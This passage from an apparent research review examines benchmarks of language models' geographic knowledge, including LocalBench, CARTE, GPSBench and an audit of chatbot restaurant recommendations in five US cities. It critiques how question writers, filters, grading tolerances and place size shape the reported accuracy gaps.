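Gao and colleagues report that web search raised Gemini's narrative accuracy by 13.6 points and lowered that of the GPT series by 11.4. But in their results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5% alone and 56.8% with search, a gain of 4.3 points. The 13.6-point difference appears only when Pro with search is compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model that scored 43.2%. Their claim of a 5.3-point gain on numerical questions has the same flaw, since Pro scored 12.8% with and without search.

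With search, GPT-4.1's accuracy on narrative questions fell from 47.0 to 35.6%. The comparison is fair, but it covers only one model and one kind of question. On numerical questions, search raised the same model's accuracy from 6.2 to 15.5%. Refusals explain little of the fall, because GPT-4.1 still answered 93% of the narrative questions and got only 38% of those right. Replies were limited to 256 tokens (word pieces), which may have cut off some answers that began by describing search results.

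Search nearly closed the income gap in WorldBench, where the World Bank publishes the answer for every country. Answers from a Reddit thread or an old county newspaper are much harder to find, so it is unsurprising that search helped less here. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones search better.

### City and countryside

*Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?* (Gao and Thebault-Spieker, 2026) follows up on LocalBench with more than 12,000 questions from the same kinds of source, and it compares urban and rural areas, which LocalBench's results don't separate. The direction of the gap depended on the source. Models did better on urban areas when the questions came from local news, where their answers about rural areas had less depth, but worse on urban areas when the questions came from social media. Gao and Thebault-Spieker conclude that models lack data on rural places,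 while slang and complicated conversations make big cities harder.

Another explanation is that the questions about cities concern more minor topics. LocalBench kept Reddit threads with a score of at least five, and if the follow-up used a similar rule, a complaint about a single bar in Chicago could easily qualify. In a small county's forum, a thread with that score is more likely to concern something most residents know about, such as a factory closing. The city would then have far more text written about it, but the fact in the question might appear only once. Matching questions by the kind of fact, such as asking about the mayor, the main employer and the school district in every place, would show whether the urban penalty remains.

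An earlier study found that ChatGPT was more likely to give local information about populous areas. Planetizen's *ChatGPT Shows Limited Knowledge in Sparsely Populated Areas* reports that in rural states such as Idaho and New Hampshire, more than 90% of people lived in counties for which the chatbot could not give specific information on environmental justice, compared with fewer than 1% in Delaware and California. The study measured whether answers were specific to the county, not whether they were correct, so a model that invented local details would also pass.

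### The regions of France

*CARTE* (Almeida Carneiro, Xypolopoulos and colleagues, 2026) compares how well language models know the 13 regions of mainland France and Corsica, using the same twelve topics for each region, from farming to local institutions. The test has 3,132 multiple-choice questions in French, each with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option that counts as wrong. The team tested 32 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, and three stronger models through their developers' services.

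The table below shows the average published scores of the 32 open models. The last column shows the scores of the best one, the French model Luciole-23B.

| Region | Questions | Average of 32 models (%) | Luciole-23B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Île-de-France (Paris) | 324 | 63.5 | 81.2 |
| Corsica | 107 | 60.2 | 77.6 |
| Grand Est | 246 | 59.2 | 77.2 |
| Brittany | 200 | 57.3 | 79.0 |
| Hauts-de-France | 190 | 57.3 | 81.6 |
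| Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes | 327 | 54.5 | 76.1 |
| Bourgogne-Franche-Comté | 329 | 54.4 | 72.9 |
| Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur | 331 | 54.3 | 70.1 |
| Normandy | 204 | 53.1 | 73.0 |
| Nouvelle-Aquitaine | 240 | 53.1 | 74.2 |
| Pays de la Loire | 144 | 52.8 | 72.2 |
| Occitanie | 212 | 51.9 | 72.2 |
| Centre-Val de Loire | 137 | 51.7 | 65.0 |
| Questions about France as a whole | 141 | 68.0 | 88.7 |

Île-de-France, the capital region, scores about 12 points higher than Centre-Val de Loire, the lowest region. Since the models rarely chose "I don't know", a blind guess would be right about 25% of the time. After the correction for guessing described earlier, Île-de-France scores 51% and Centre-Val de Loire 36%, a gap of about 16 points.

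The middle of the table is much less certain. Two regions with 200 questions each could easily differ by 5 points just because one got harder questions. The ranking also doesn't follow population. Corsica is the least populous region and comes second, while Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes, which contains Lyon, has more than twenty times as many people and scores lower.

Almeida Carneiro and colleagues note that the order of the regions was stable across French, European and general-purpose models, and take this as a sign that the order reflects how well training text covers each region. But all the models answered the same questions, so harder questions about one region would lower every model's score there.

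The mix of topics may explain part of the gap, and the published figures are enough to check this. The models scored highest on questions about institutions, averaging 68%, and population was among the hardest topics, at 50%. Institutions make up 41 of the 324 questions on Île-de-France but only 5 of the 137 on Centre-Val de Loire. If the models had scored their average for each topic in both regions, Île-de-France would have reached 57.6% and Centre-Val de Loire 55.7%. The mix of topics therefore accounts for about 2 of the 12 points. The rest could come from differences in what the models know or in how hard the questions are within a topic.

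The stronger models did far better overall. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got about 95% right, and two versions of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, got 85 to 87%. There are no regional scores for these three, so CARTE doesn't show whether the Paris advantage persists in them. Among the open models, accuracy rose by about 28 points for each tenfold increase in size.

A subset of 220 questions tests regional vocabulary and expressions. French-specific models had no advantage on it, and the multilingual Mistral Nemo had the best score, 78.6%. Each region's score on this subset is based on 11 to 21 questions, so the scores are too uncertain to rank. The test omits France's overseas regions, such as Guadeloupe and Mayotte.

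Studies in India also find that models do better on well-known places. *SANSKRITI* (2025) tested knowledge of Indian culture by state. Models did relatively well on Delhi and Maharashtra, which contains Mumbai, and poorly on the north-eastern states of Sikkim, Tripura and Arunachal Pradesh, as well as on Bihar, which has more than 100 million people. States with internationally famous cities tended to score higher, so prominence seems to matter more than population. *Common to Whom?* (2026) asked about everyday customs that vary between Indian regions, and eight leading models got only 13.4 to 20.9% right. Their answers matched the broad custom but missed the regional version.

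### How the question writer and the filters shape the pattern

Gemini 3 Flash wrote 4,354 questions for CARTE from documents that people had selected. Two volunteers checked about a quarter of the questions and judged 88.8% of those correct, 7.2% incorrect and 3.9% uncertain. Claude Opus 5 then screened the rest, using the volunteers' verdicts as a guide, and rewrote some questions and rejected others.

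A model that writes questions can affect regional scores. It has to invent plausible wrong answers, which is harder for a region it knows poorly, and it may favour distinctive facts. One CARTE question asks which territory, annexed in 1768, went on using Italian in its notaries' records until the mid-19th century. Anyone who knows when France took Corsica can answer without knowing anything about notaries. Corsica's history and language set it apart from the mainland, so wrong options are probably easier to rule out in questions about Corsica than in those about Centre-Val de Loire, which may partly explain why the island ranks so high.

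A test can also favour models from the same family as the one that wrote its questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored about 89% on the hardest questions, while the GLM models scored 62 to 70%. Almeida Carneiro and colleagues acknowledge that some of this lead may come from Gemini's familiarity with questions written by an earlier Gemini model.

If Claude Opus 5 knows some regions less well, it will also miss more errors in questions about those regions. The volunteers' sample could show whether errors are more common in some regions, but the published error rates are for the whole country.

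Filtering by difficulty has a more predictable effect. Removing easy questions can shrink the gap between regions, and so can removing questions that no model can answer, because most of the latter concern the less-known region. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly for one region and 30 of 100 for another, removing 10 questions that no model can answer from the first set and 40 from the second raises its scores to 67% and 50%.

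CARTE's procedure was more careful than that. Volunteers reviewed the 190 questions that fewer than 10% of the open models answered correctly. They kept 149 and removed 41, usually because sources conflicted or more than one answer was defensible. Removing the 41 must have only a small effect on the national average, but a region with few questions could gain several points if many of them were about that region. The review also covered only questions that most models got wrong, so it would have missed errors in the answer key that the models also made.

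LocalBench filtered its questions before any model took the test. One of the filter's nine criteria rejects questions that are trivial or too specialised, and the filter agreed with human labellers least often on this criterion, 88.6% of the time. A model used as a filter may classify facts about a remote county as too specialised if they were missing from its training data. If so, the filter would have removed rural questions that the tested models would have failed, making the rural score look better than it should. Publishing the rejected questions by type of county would show whether this happened.

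### Inside cities

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tested what models know about the places inside a city. They built 2,100 multiple-choice questions per city from OpenStreetMap, a volunteer-maintained map, and a public list of venues from the company Foursquare. Some questions ask which of several names is a real place in the city, with invented names as wrong answers. Others ask how places relate, such as which are near each other, or ask for an attribute, such as the length of a road.

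The team began with Beijing, London and New York, then added Cairo, Kabul and Sucre, in Bolivia, as cities with less written about them online. They conclude that models make more errors on these three. The table gives the average, in per cent, across the seven models they tested on all six cities.

| City | Which places exist | How places relate | Overall | Random guessing, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
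| New York | 50 | 41 | 46 | 34 |
| Sucre | 48 | 35 | 42 | 35 |
| Beijing | 41 | 40 | 42 | 36 |
| Kabul | 47 | 34 | 41 | 34 |
| Cairo | 45 | 35 | 40 | 37 |
| London | 42 | 37 | 40 | 37 |

New York scores clearly higher than the other five cities, which are within about 3 points of one another, with London lowest. The claim holds better on questions about how places relate, where the three added cities have the lowest scores, all below random guessing. But on questions about which places exist, those three score higher than both London and Beijing.

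The test design may explain this odd result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B invented the false names, and those for Kabul may have been less convincing than those for London. The maps of Kabul and Sucre may also include mostly better-known places, while the London map includes thousands of obscure cafés.

The test is also a weak measure of knowledge in general. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored 43% on Beijing, while the Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion scored 41%. The best model scored 50%. Auditing how chatbots handle neighbourhoods in everyday use needs a different approach.

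### Missing facts or a limit of design

Gao and colleagues argue that models' failures on LocalBench come more from a limit in the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, than from a lack of training data. Their main evidence is that even the best models got very few numerical questions right and that larger Qwen models did no better than smaller ones. They recommend new designs with built-in ways of representing geography.

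The Qwen comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Narrative accuracy was 22.9% for the 8-billion-parameter model and between 27 and 28% for the four larger ones, and the differences among those four could be due to chance. The largest Qwen model scored highest on numerical questions. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0 and 52.5% on the narrative questions, far above any Qwen model. As far as outsiders know, they are also transformers. If so, differences in size or training must explain the gap. CARTE, which compared many more models, also found a clear gain from size.

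A simpler explanation is that the facts hardly appear in training text. One LocalBench indicator is the number of one-person businesses in the information industry per 1,000 residents in 2018. Few people have written that figure in a sentence with the county's name, and *LMEnt* found that passages containing both the subject and the answer were the best predictor of a right answer. Some of the Reddit questions concern events from 2024 and 2025, after GPT-4o's training text ended, so it could not have recalled them whatever its design.

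Other studies point the same way:

- *From Facts to Folklore* (2025) tested six models on terms from Bengali culture, and accuracy rose with a term's popularity. Supplying a passage about the term also improved accuracy, so the models could use the information when they had it.
- Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, wrote questions about facts found in the Cantonese or Bavarian edition of Wikipedia but missing from the Mandarin or German one. Models failed on them. Difficulty with the smaller language could be part of the cause.
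- Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker, two of whom also worked on LocalBench, cited earlier research in 2025 that traced such weaknesses to a lack of detailed local data in training text.

To reduce errors, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on thousands of true and false statements about places, and its score on a version of their test rose from 35 to 49%. None of the training statements was identical to a test question, but they came from the same map data, so the model may have learned partly what a false statement looks like in this test. Its score on a general knowledge test fell by about 5 points.

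None of this rules out an architectural limit. A transformer may need to see a figure many more times than a better design would, in which case models would miss rare facts partly because of their architecture. LocalBench can't separate the effects of rarity and architecture, because Gao and colleagues did not vary or measure how often each fact appears in the training text.

Two experiments could test why a model scores differently on urban and rural counties. A tester could give the model a county's census table and ask the same numerical questions. If the model then answered correctly, its earlier errors would come from poor recall, not from difficulty handling local numbers. The tester could also use a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo-2, and count how often each county's name appears close to each answer. If urban and rural counties with equal counts had equal scores,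 missing text would explain the gap. If a gap remained, the cause would have to be the question writer, the filters or the model's design.

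## Whether accuracy falls as places get smaller

The strongest models correctly answer about two thirds or more of the questions on American national statistics, while slightly older models got very few figures right for individual US counties. The size of the places may explain this gap, but so may differences in the models, the facts and the grading rules. To isolate the effect of size, a tester has to test the same models at several scales, preferably using the same places.

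### The same points at three levels

Truong and colleagues did this in GPSBench for one kind of knowledge, naming a town from its coordinates. They checked fourteen models' replies at the city, province and country levels. All the scores are for the same points, so the choice of places can't explain the differences between them. The table gives the percentage right for eight of the models and the average of all fourteen.

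| Model | Country | Province | City | City score as a share of province score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5 | 72.9 | 23.0 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.8 | 69.1 | 17.1 | 25 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.4 | 61.7 | 16.8 | 27 |
| GPT-5.1 | 81.1 | 61.2 | 12.9 | 21 |
| Mistral Large | 91.8 | 60.0 | 10.6 | 18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0 | 48.9 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 86.5 | 52.5 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.4 | 26.4 | 1.0 | 4 |
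| Average of 14 | 80.9 | 49.0 | 7.3 | 15 |

A model that names the right city has normally found the right province too, so the last column estimates how often a model that had the province also had the city. (The paper gives GPT-5.1 a city score of 12.9% in one place and 2.5% in another, and GPT-5-mini the reverse. A third set of its results agrees with the 12.9%.)

Every model did worse at each finer level, and on average the largest drop came at the last step, to the city. Larger models were only slightly better at that level. The biggest Qwen3 model named the right province twice as often as the smallest, but still got the city wrong about 97% of the time. Moving the points by up to a kilometre hardly changed the scores at any level, so the models' errors must usually be much larger than a kilometre.

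In a typical miss, GPT-4.1 was given the coordinates of Emure-Ekiti, a town in south-western Nigeria, and answered Akure, a state capital about 35 kilometres away. Truong and colleagues describe the state as correct, but Akure is the capital of Ondo State and Emure-Ekiti is in neighbouring Ekiti State. The model got the country right but the state and town wrong.

Some of the scores may also depend on how much a model wrote. On the paper's fourth level, labelled region, eight of the fourteen models scored lower than they did on cities. The prompt asks only for a city name, so the likely cause is that few replies mentioned a region, not that the models knew less about regions. Replies that gave only a city name may have lost credit for the province in the same way.

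The score also depends on more than the level of the unit. Stillman and Kruspe, in *Biased Geolocation in LLMs*, gave four open models 20 random points on land in each of 177 countries. On average, the models put 12 to 17 of the 20 points on the right continent but only 1 to 8 (7 to 40%) in the right country. In GPSBench the country scores run from 59 to 97%. Stillman and Kruspe used older and mostly smaller models, which explains some of the difference. Their points were also harder, because a random point usually falls in countryside or desert, while every GPSBench point is at or near a town of more than 15,000 people. They also counted each country equally, so very small countries, where a random point is never far from a border, counted as much as large ones.

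### Three things "smaller" can mean

Researchers use "scale" to mean administrative level (from countries through provinces and counties to towns), population, or distance. Distance here means the tolerance, or how far an answer can be from the true location and still count as correct.

Administrative level, population and area can disagree about how small a place is. The Shire of East Pilbara, in Western Australia, is a local council area, the same administrative level as the councils of suburban Sydney. It has only about 10,000 people but covers more ground than Germany. A model could misplace one of the shire's towns by 300 kilometres and still put it in the right council area.

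Each measure can also make accuracy fall as places get smaller even if the model's knowledge doesn't change.

### More possible answers at finer levels

In *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?*, Horde-Vo, Duckham and He (2026) used public boundary data to build an index of 263 countries, 3,661 provinces and 47,217 units that they label cities. A random guess from this index would have a 1 in 263 chance of picking the right country and a 1 in 47,217 chance of picking the right city.

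Models make informed guesses, but the same problem affects these too. Suppose a model can place a pair of coordinates to within about 50 kilometres. It will nearly always name the right country, often the right province and seldom the right town. Its knowledge of the location is the same in all three cases, but the question gets more specific.

A rough calculation shows how much of the GPSBench result this could explain. The gazetteer file behind the test has 32,709 towns. If they are spread over about 3,661 provinces, there are about nine per province, so a model that always knew the province and always named its largest town would be right about 11% of the time. The average model's figure in the last column of the table is 15%, and nine of the fourteen models are below 11%. The city scores for those nine are not evidence that they can match coordinates to any town beyond the main one in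 each province. The best models clearly can, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure is 32%. The 11% is only approximate because the province and town counts come from different sources.

A short list of options also makes a fine-grained question easier. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models which Austrian state each of 840 points was in, using a grid with points 10 kilometres apart. GPT-4o was right for 81% and Gemini 2.0 Flash for 86%. The models in GPSBench averaged only 49% at the province level, although most of them are newer. The Austrian question was easier because it named the country and left nine possible answers. A model that always answered Lower Austria would have scored 23%.

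Within Austria, a state's size did not predict accuracy. GPT-4o got every point right in Tyrol but only 47% in Salzburg, although Salzburg is larger than Vorarlberg (69%) and Burgenland (81%). Gemini got 88% in Salzburg, so the models had low accuracy in different states.

Smaller areas create another difficulty when a question asks what an area contains. They contain fewer things, so more of these questions should have false premises, such as asking for something of a given type in a region that has none. *MultiGlobeQA* includes 3,589 false-premise questions, 7.8% of its English set. It set no target for their number and kept whatever its sampling produced. Accuracy on small areas would then be lower for models that tend to accept a question's assumptions and higher for models that readily answer "there are none." The answers come from a map database, so a missing entry would also cause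 a valid question to be treated as having a false premise, and missing entries are probably more common for minor places in thinly mapped countries.

A low score on small units can also come from the form of the question. In *GeoBenchmark* (Abayomi, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), two small open models answered questions about direction, distance and whether areas touch or contain one another. Some of the places came from British electoral ward boundaries. The models got 52 to 63% right when a question involved one relation, and less than 35% when it combined three. Two thirds of the questions were yes-or-no, where guessing gives 50%. The fall from one relation to three shows that the models had trouble combining facts. The test has no matching questions about large areas, so it can't show whether the wards' small size lowered the scores.

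### Units with the same label

Horde-Vo and colleagues point out that a "city" in their index is not the same kind of place in every country, which complicates comparing "city-level" results across countries. They use "city level" for convenience to mean the second level below the country in the boundary data. In France this level consists of the 96 départements of mainland France and Corsica, and in Australia it consists of local government areas such as East Pilbara. A French département typically has several hundred thousand people and dozens or hundreds of municipalities.

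In GPSBench, by contrast, a city is a single settlement with a recorded population above 15,000. A model that placed a French town in the right département would be correct at the city level in the other study but only at a coarser level in GPSBench. Provinces, the units just below the country, vary as much, from more than 100 million people in parts of China to a few thousand in some small states. As with regional averages, where the borders lie affects the result. If the smallest units in one country are ten times the size of those in another, accuracy will seem to fall more gently in the first country.

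### How much distance the grader allows

Many studies of place location count an answer as correct if it falls within 161 kilometres (100 miles) of the true position. A circle of that radius covers about 81,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Austria. A model that gave the capital's coordinates for every place in a country would be marked correct for every village in Lebanon but wrong for almost every town in Kazakhstan.

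Accuracy can only fall or stay level as the tolerance gets tighter, since every answer within 10 kilometres is also within 161. The size of the fall depends as much on the chosen distances as on the model. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille asked 29 open models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous municipalities in France. The best, a base version of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, missed by 87 kilometres on average. If its errors followed a bell curve and were spread evenly in all directions, 93% of its answers would fall within 161 kilometres, 6% within 25 kilometres and 1% within 10. Depending on the tolerance, the same answers could therefore support a claim that the model knows where French towns are or that it has almost no idea.

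An error of 87 kilometres does reflect knowledge, because a model that always gave the centre of France would miss by roughly 280 kilometres if the towns were spread evenly. But the test covers only the largest of about 35,000 municipalities, and Decoupes and Guille don't break the errors down by population, so the test can't show whether accuracy falls for smaller towns. The best result also came from a model without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Decoupes and Guille found that this training generally made larger models' geographic answers worse.

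Decoupes and Guille also drew maps of France by joining up the positions that a model gave for towns along the border. The outline from Mistral Small is recognisable, but the one from the older Mistral 7B is badly distorted. Much of the distortion came from a fault in some Mistral and Llama models, which left the minus sign off negative longitudes and so placed towns west of the Greenwich meridian the same distance east of it. This fault would put Brest, at the tip of Brittany, in Champagne, about 660 kilometres away. The model may still have the right distance between Brest and the meridian, but an average error in kilometres does not distinguish a missing minus sign from complete ignorance of the town. The fault affects only towns in the west of the country.

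Horde-Vo and colleagues show how much the choice of measure can change a conclusion. Their November 2026 study tests text encoders rather than chatbots. An encoder turns a passage into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. Search systems use encoders to find relevant documents. Because encoders don't write answers, the results are weak evidence of what a chatbot can recall, but they apply to the search step that a chatbot might rely on.

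The task was to match a place name in a news story or Wikipedia article to its entry in the index. The team tested five encoders with two search methods. In the first, the encoder compared the passage with all entries at once. In the second, it worked down from continent to country, province and city, keeping only the best few candidates at each step. The team ran both methods on four collections of text, with two kinds of description for each entry, which gives 40 comparisons between the methods.

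The hierarchy raised the share of places put in the right country in 38 of the 40 comparisons. For the encoder BGE, that share rose from 26% to 84% on news stories about epidemics. The share of places put within 161 kilometres of their true location rose in 20 comparisons, fell in 19 and stayed the same in one. It fell in all ten comparisons that used Wikipedia articles chosen for their ambiguous place names. Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that encoders represent provinces poorly, so a search that must pass through the right province can miss a town that a direct search would have found.

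Part of the difference comes from the measures themselves. When no entry fits exactly, the search can return a larger unit, such as New South Wales for a mention of Sydney. That answer gets the country right, but the grader measures distance from the centre of the unit, and the centre of New South Wales is several hundred kilometres from Sydney.

### Shared names

Few countries share a name, but many towns and counties do. In the index, 17.1% of entries share a name with another entry. Shared names affect tests that give a name and ask for a location, but they can't explain the GPSBench result, because those questions give coordinates.

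Repeated names are most common in the United States, where 55.6% of the 3,200 entries share a name with another American entry, compared with 9.3% in Brazil. The American entries are mostly counties, and about thirty of them are called Washington. Horde-Vo and colleagues mapped the errors of one of their best set-ups and found that they clustered. In two of the four collections, accuracy was below 50% in parts of the United States and below 25% in western China. They suspect repeated names, such as European town names in America, but say that they did not separate the possible causes. Most of the errors involved the wrong country. Confusing one Washington County with another would give the wrong state but the right country, so the 55.6% doesn't explain these errors, though names shared between countries might.

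Models can also do badly on well-documented places that share their names with others. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) found that models did surprisingly badly at naming the country of North American cities, although their training text was mostly English. Many of these cities share names with European ones, such as Paris, Rome and Athens, and the models chose the European cities. In a list of cities with more than 100,000 people, the United States had the most cities with shared names and China the second most. The paper doesn't explain China's rank, but one possible reason is that Chinese names written in different characters often become identical in the Latin alphabet, as with the two cities called Suzhou.

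Their study compares ten models, five of them generative, on four indicators. One is a country-guessing task, which they ran first with 232 capitals and then with 4,913 cities of more than 100,000 people. The question is the same both times, so the number of possible answers doesn't change. The table gives the percentage right for the five generative models.

| Model | All capitals | All large cities | African capitals | African large cities |
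|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 90.7 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.4 | 77.3 | 88.9 | 70.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 81.1 | 74.8 | 83.3 | 68.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 54.9 | 70.8 | 66.7 | 66.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 51.1 | 60.3 | 55.6 | 55.3 |

Three models did better on capitals than on large cities, while the two Mistral models did the reverse. The two lists cover different parts of the world. Oceania has 24 of the 232 capitals, many on small islands, but only 30 of the 4,913 cities. Decoupes and colleagues think the Mistral models' poor knowledge of island states lowered their score on capitals. In Africa, where islands matter less, the other three models scored 10 to 18 points higher on capitals than on large cities, while the Mistral models scored almost the same on both. These models are now old, and all but GPT-3.5 are small, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

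### Prominence or size

African capitals are usually both large and often written about, so either their size or the amount of text about them could explain the higher accuracy on capitals. People nearly always write more about larger places, as with London compared with Strumpshaw. If accuracy depends on how much text mentions a place, it will be lower for smaller places even if population has no effect of its own.

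The strongest evidence that prominence matters comes from research on how models learn facts. The training experiment by Chan and colleagues, *LMEnt* and *Beyond Questions* all link right answers to how much people have written about a subject. But none of the three compared towns of equal size that differ in how much people have written about them.

Some results from place tests point the same way. For example, thinly populated Corsica scored high in CARTE, and populous Bihar scored low in *SANSKRITI*. In an extreme example from the Austrian study, Abbasi and colleagues asked their two models 100 times for the coordinates of St Anne's Column, a monument in the centre of Innsbruck. The typical error was 268 metres for GPT-4o and 317 metres for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The same models put about one point in six in the wrong state, so they located the column far more precisely than they drew the borders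 of Salzburg or Carinthia.

One monument is weak evidence, though. The column stands close to several better-known landmarks, and most of the error was a consistent shift towards them. Answering with the position of Innsbruck's old town would have been about as accurate.

Decoupes and colleagues tried to measure prominence directly by checking which cities appear in a model's vocabulary. Older models such as BERT have a fixed list of words and word pieces, built from the most frequent words in their training text. BERT's list included 34% of the large cities in North America, 23% of those in Europe and 5% of those in Africa. In these older models, countries with fewer cities on the list also tended to do worse on the other indicators. The method fails for the generative models behind chatbots, because their lists consist mostly of word fragments. The few city names they include tend to be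 ordinary words as well, such as Bath.

Their other two indicators instead measure whether a model's internal numbers for two cities are more alike when the cities are close together. The match was weak everywhere, and better in Europe and Asia than in Africa. The last indicator divides the difference between two cities' internal numbers by the distance between them, after adding one to each. Europe's average is 23 to 28% above Oceania's in all eight models for which they report it. This steady ratio probably reflects the map more than the models, because a remote continent gets a low value from this formula even if a model treats all cities alike. The indicator is therefore weak evidence that European cities are unusually isolated in the models, or that cities in Oceania are unusually close to everything.

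In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) also try to relate bias to population. They wrote 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as the emergency phone number, and asked 32 models in 12 languages without naming a country. They then recorded which countries' answers the models gave. An index of 1 means that a country's answers came up exactly as often as chance would predict. Among Spanish-speaking countries, Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States were above 1, and Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua were below.

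The index rises with the logarithm of a country's population. A fit on the logarithm explains 41% of the variation between countries (R² = 0.41), compared with 14% for a straight-line fit on population itself. The index is about 0.19 higher for each tenfold increase in population, such as from 1 million to 10 million people or from 10 million to 100 million. Size seems to matter, but the same number of additional people makes much less difference in a larger country.

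This result is only indirect evidence about recall, because it shows which country a model assumes when the question doesn't specify one. A model may know Bolivia's emergency number and still give Mexico's. The fit uses the number of speakers rather than the amount of text, so it can't separate the effect of prominence from that of size, and it leaves more than half of the variation unexplained. Prominence does not obviously explain the rest, since Australia and New Zealand are both well documented and both fell below 1. The comparison covers 49 countries and regions, and nobody has shown that the same curve holds for towns.

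### What the studies held constant

To show that accuracy falls because places are smaller, a test would have to keep the number of possible answers the same at every scale, use comparable units, remove or resolve shared names, and compare places with similar amounts of text about them. None of these studies did all four, and the table shows what each one controlled.

| Study | What changes | Same places at each step | Same number of possible answers | Amount of text about each place |
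|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truong and colleagues | Country to province to city | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Stillman and Kruspe | Continent to country | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Horde-Vo and colleagues | Country to within 161 km | Yes | No | Not measured |
| Decoupes and colleagues | Capitals to all large cities | No | Yes | Rough measure, older models only |
| Abbasi and colleagues | State to single monument | No | No | Not measured |

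GPSBench gives the firmest result. The models could identify roughly where a point was but usually could not name the town there. The same points were used at every level, so the drop in accuracy can't come from obscure places being more common at the finer one. This shows that the models' geographic knowledge is coarse, but not that it is worse for small towns than for large ones, because Truong and colleagues haven't published scores by population. To vary the difficulty, they sorted the test points into three population bands: above 500,000, from 100,000 to 500,000, and below 100,000. With 3,400 points in this task, a breakdown by band would be easy to produce, though it would not control for prominence. In 2025, Decoupes and colleagues called for a dataset with places spread evenly over neighbourhoods, cities, states and countries in both well-covered and poorly covered parts of the world.

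Existing collections of text would make a poor starting point for testing whether accuracy falls as places get smaller. Citing earlier research, Decoupes and colleagues note that about 85% of the place references in a set of English tweets about an earthquake in Ecuador named only the country. For hurricanes in the United States, about 15% did, and the rest included states and streets. A comparison of small and large places using such data would mostly compare the United States with everywhere else.

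A more direct test would sort towns into four groups by size and by how often they are mentioned. Davos, a Swiss resort of about 11,000 people that hosts the World Economic Forum, would count as small and often mentioned, while many Chinese cities of more than a million would count as large and rarely mentioned, at least in English text. The tester could count mentions in a published training corpus and question a model trained on it, such as OLMo-2. Each question would ask which province contains the town, with four neighbouring provinces as options, and towns with shared names would be left out. By the earlier calculation, about 385 towns in each group would be enough to detect a gap of 10 points at middling accuracy.

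If the two small groups scored as well as the two large ones, differences in how often places are mentioned would explain why accuracy falls with size. An auditor would still need the accuracy figure that doesn't control for mentions, because most small towns are rarely mentioned, and their residents get the lower accuracy whatever its cause.

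## Audits of systems as people use them

People ask chatbots where to eat, what happened in their country this week or what to see on a trip, and few ask for a town's longitude. The common questions have no single right answer, but a tester can check parts of the reply against a record, such as whether a recommended restaurant exists or which country a cited newspaper comes from.

### Restaurants in five American cities

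Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Each request described a user by household income (five levels), age (eight), sex (two) and residence (four, from local resident to tourist), which gave 320 combinations. The prompt included the neighbourhood's name, its coordinates and a radius of 5 kilometres, and asked for the names of ten restaurants and nothing else. The team then repeated the exercise, this time requiring the model to choose from a list of 100 real venues. The two runs totalled 972,800 queries.

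A program compared each name with a list of food venues the team had merged from two databases in 2024. In the first run, 31.1% of the names matched no real venue nearby, and 94.2% of the real venues within 5 kilometres never appeared for any profile. The table gives both figures for the two model families where the team tested an older and a newer version.

| Model | Names with no matching venue (%) | Real venues never named (%) |
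|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 35.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24.3 | 91.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.7 | 95.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23.5 | 90.4 |
| Average of all five models | 31.1 | 94.2 |

The newer models improved on both measures, but about a quarter of their names still had no match. The last column understates the progress in coverage, since GPT-6 Luna named nearly four times as many of the real venues as GPT-4o mini (8.9% compared with 2.3%).

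Web search made less difference than the newer models did. With search on, GPT-6 Luna gave significantly fewer unmatched names in only two of the five cities, and it left out significantly more real venues in three. The same neighbourhoods did worst with and without search, and the correlation between the two versions across neighbourhoods was 0.88 for unmatched names and 0.93 for venues never named. Unlike the World Bank figures in WorldBench, restaurant information is scattered across many sites, and search results probably favour restaurants that many people have written about.

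### What counted as an invented restaurant

Chen and colleagues call every unmatched name a hallucination, but a real restaurant would also fail to match if it opened after 2024, lies just outside the radius or has a slightly different name in the databases. As a check, the team added Yelp listings from April 2026, and the neighbourhood rates with and without them had a correlation of 0.986. So the same neighbourhoods have high rates with either list, but the correlation doesn't show how much the average rate fell.

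The 31.1% is also a share of distinct names, not of recommendations. Suppose a model repeats 12 real restaurants in nearly all its 320 replies for a neighbourhood and adds six invented names once each. A third of its distinct names are invented, but only 6 of its 3,200 recommendations are. The audit therefore doesn't show how often the model recommends a restaurant that doesn't exist, which could be well below 31% of the time.

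The prompt may also have raised the figure. A model that could correctly name only four restaurants in a neighbourhood still had to list ten, with no option to say it had no more. In an ordinary conversation, it could have stopped at four.

### Why richer neighbourhoods had more unmatched names

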